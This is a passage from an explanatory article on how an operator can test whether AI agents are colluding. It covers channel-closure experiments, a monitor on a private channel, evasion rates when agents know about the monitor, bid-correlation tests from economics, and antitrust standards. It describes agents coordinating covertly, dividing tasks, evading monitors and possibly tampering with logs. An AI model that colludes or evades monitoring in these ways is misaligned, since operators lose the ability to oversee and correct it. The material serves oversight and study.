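| A and B agreed on a rule earlier | Persists | Persists | Falls |
| Both react to the same changing feed | Persists | Falls | Persists |
| They share a model and prompt | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| They use a second, unknown channel | Persists | Persists if notes wait for B | Persists if the copy finds the channel |

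A shared prompt and an unknown channel can give the same results in all three tests. To distinguish them, the investigator can run B alone on a recording of its original tasks. If B still opens the page, the visit can be explained without an unknown channel.

#### An overlap that persists

Suppose the investigator closes the channel on a random 100 of 200 similar jobs. A and B open the same rare page on 30 of the jobs with the channel open and 27 of those with it closed.

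The experiment is too small to show whether the channel matters. The estimated effect is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +16, so messages could account for half of the overlap or none of it. To narrow the interval to ±3 points, the investigator would need about 1,700 jobs in each condition.

Suppose the investigator runs that many and finds an overlap of 30% with the channel open and 29% with it closed. Current messages on that channel explain very little of the overlap. A and B could still be following a rule they agreed on last week, so the investigator replaces B with a fresh copy. If the overlap is still 28%, an earlier agreement is unlikely. If the copy also opens the page as often when it runs alone, the shared model, prompt and tasks are enough to explain the link.

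If replacing B had cut the overlap to 10%, the cause would probably have been something in B's memory. It might have been an agreement with A, or B might have learned from its own earlier jobs that the page was useful. The investigator would have to read the memory to tell which.

Choosing the jobs at random matters because other conditions may change when a channel closes. The Moltbook shutdown, for example, interrupted the agents' schedules and their conversations at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

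#### Exposing a private channel

*Colosseum* includes an experiment of this kind with agents instructed to collude. A monitoring model read the private channel and posted a report on the public board whenever it saw members dividing up tasks among themselves. In 40 pairs of runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 (p = 0.014).

The result is good evidence that exposing the channel weakened the coalition, but it doesn't show exactly why. The colluders may have changed their plans after seeing the report, or the other agents may have used the information to choose better tasks. An experiment that removed the private messages without announcing anything would help separate these effects.

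Agents may also behave differently if they know someone is watching. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about their monitor, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. An investigator who announces that a channel is about to close may give agents time to find another.

If a link between agents disappears when a communication channel closes, the agents were using information from that channel. But closing the channel would also disrupt permitted teamwork, so the investigator still has to check the agents' instructions and permissions to tell whether they colluded.

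### How economics and law treat parallel conduct

Economists face a similar problem when firms bid for contracts. Competing firms' bids rise and fall together because everyone charges more for a difficult job. In *Deciding between Competition and Collusion* (2003), Bajari and Ye tested whether bids are independent after accounting for costs that the researcher can observe. In simplified form, the model is

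bᵢₜ = βxᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

where bᵢₜ is firm i's bid on contract t, xᵢₜ is a measure of its costs, such as its distance from the site, and eᵢₜ is the part of the bid that those costs don't explain. If the firms compete and their remaining costs are unrelated, one firm's unexplained part should be independent of another's. A correlation suggests that the firms may have set their bids together.

Firms may share costs that the researcher can't see, and these can make their bids correlated without collusion. Suppose two firms inspect a building site and both find bad soil, which doesn't appear in the data. Both will bid higher than the model predicts. If shared costs like this account for 30% of the variance in the unexplained part of each firm's bids, the correlation between those parts will be 0.3. Over 100 contracts, this would typically give a p-value of about 0.002, even if the firms never spoke.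 Similarly, a shared prompt or task queue that wasn't recorded can produce correlations between AI agents that aren't colluding.

The test can also miss a real cartel. If two firms each work out a competitive bid separately and then add an agreed 10%, their bids are higher but no more correlated than before.

Bajari and Ye also test for exchangeability, which means that a firm responds to all its rivals' costs in the same way. A cartel member might treat its partner's costs differently from a competitor's. For agents, the investigator could send A the same suggestion under B's name on some jobs and under C's on others, where C has the same role as B. If A follows the suggestion much more often when it seems to come from B, A and B may have a special relationship, or they may just have worked together more often.

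#### Why parallel behaviour is not proof of agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone doesn't prove one. It went further in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), ruling that a lawsuit can't proceed if it supports its claim of conspiracy only with parallel conduct.

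Before inferring collusion between firms, courts look for evidence beyond similar pricing, often called plus factors. One is that a firm acted against its own interest in a way that would make sense only if its rivals did the same. Another is that the firms communicated shortly before they changed their prices. For AI agents, a similar sign would be an agent giving up part of its own score to help another, especially if it had just received a request.

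Operators may want to prevent some conduct that the legal standard allows. Section 1 requires an agreement, so a firm that matches a rival's published price without one generally doesn't violate it. An operator may still want to stop its pricing agents from doing this because it also cares about the result.

#### Evidence for opening an investigation

An operator can reasonably start an investigation on much weaker evidence than it would need to assign blame. Suppose one group of agents in a thousand colludes, and a detector catches 38% of colluding groups with a 1% false-alarm rate, as the best method does on NARCBench's hardest tasks. Among 100,000 groups, it would flag 38 of the 100 that collude and 999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be correct.

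Shutting down every flagged group would punish 26 honest groups for each colluding one. Reading all 27 groups' messages to find the one that colludes could easily be worth the time, especially if the agents can do serious harm. The operator could also close channels on randomly chosen jobs, which is easy to reverse.

In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court demanded more evidence partly because making companies search their records for a lawsuit is expensive. An operator usually has the agents' logs already, so reviewing them costs much less. The main danger is that reviews become penalties. If the operator pauses every team it flags, for example, honest teams will lose work because they coordinate well.

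Saving the logs requires the least evidence of all, since it harms nobody and the agents may not leave them intact.
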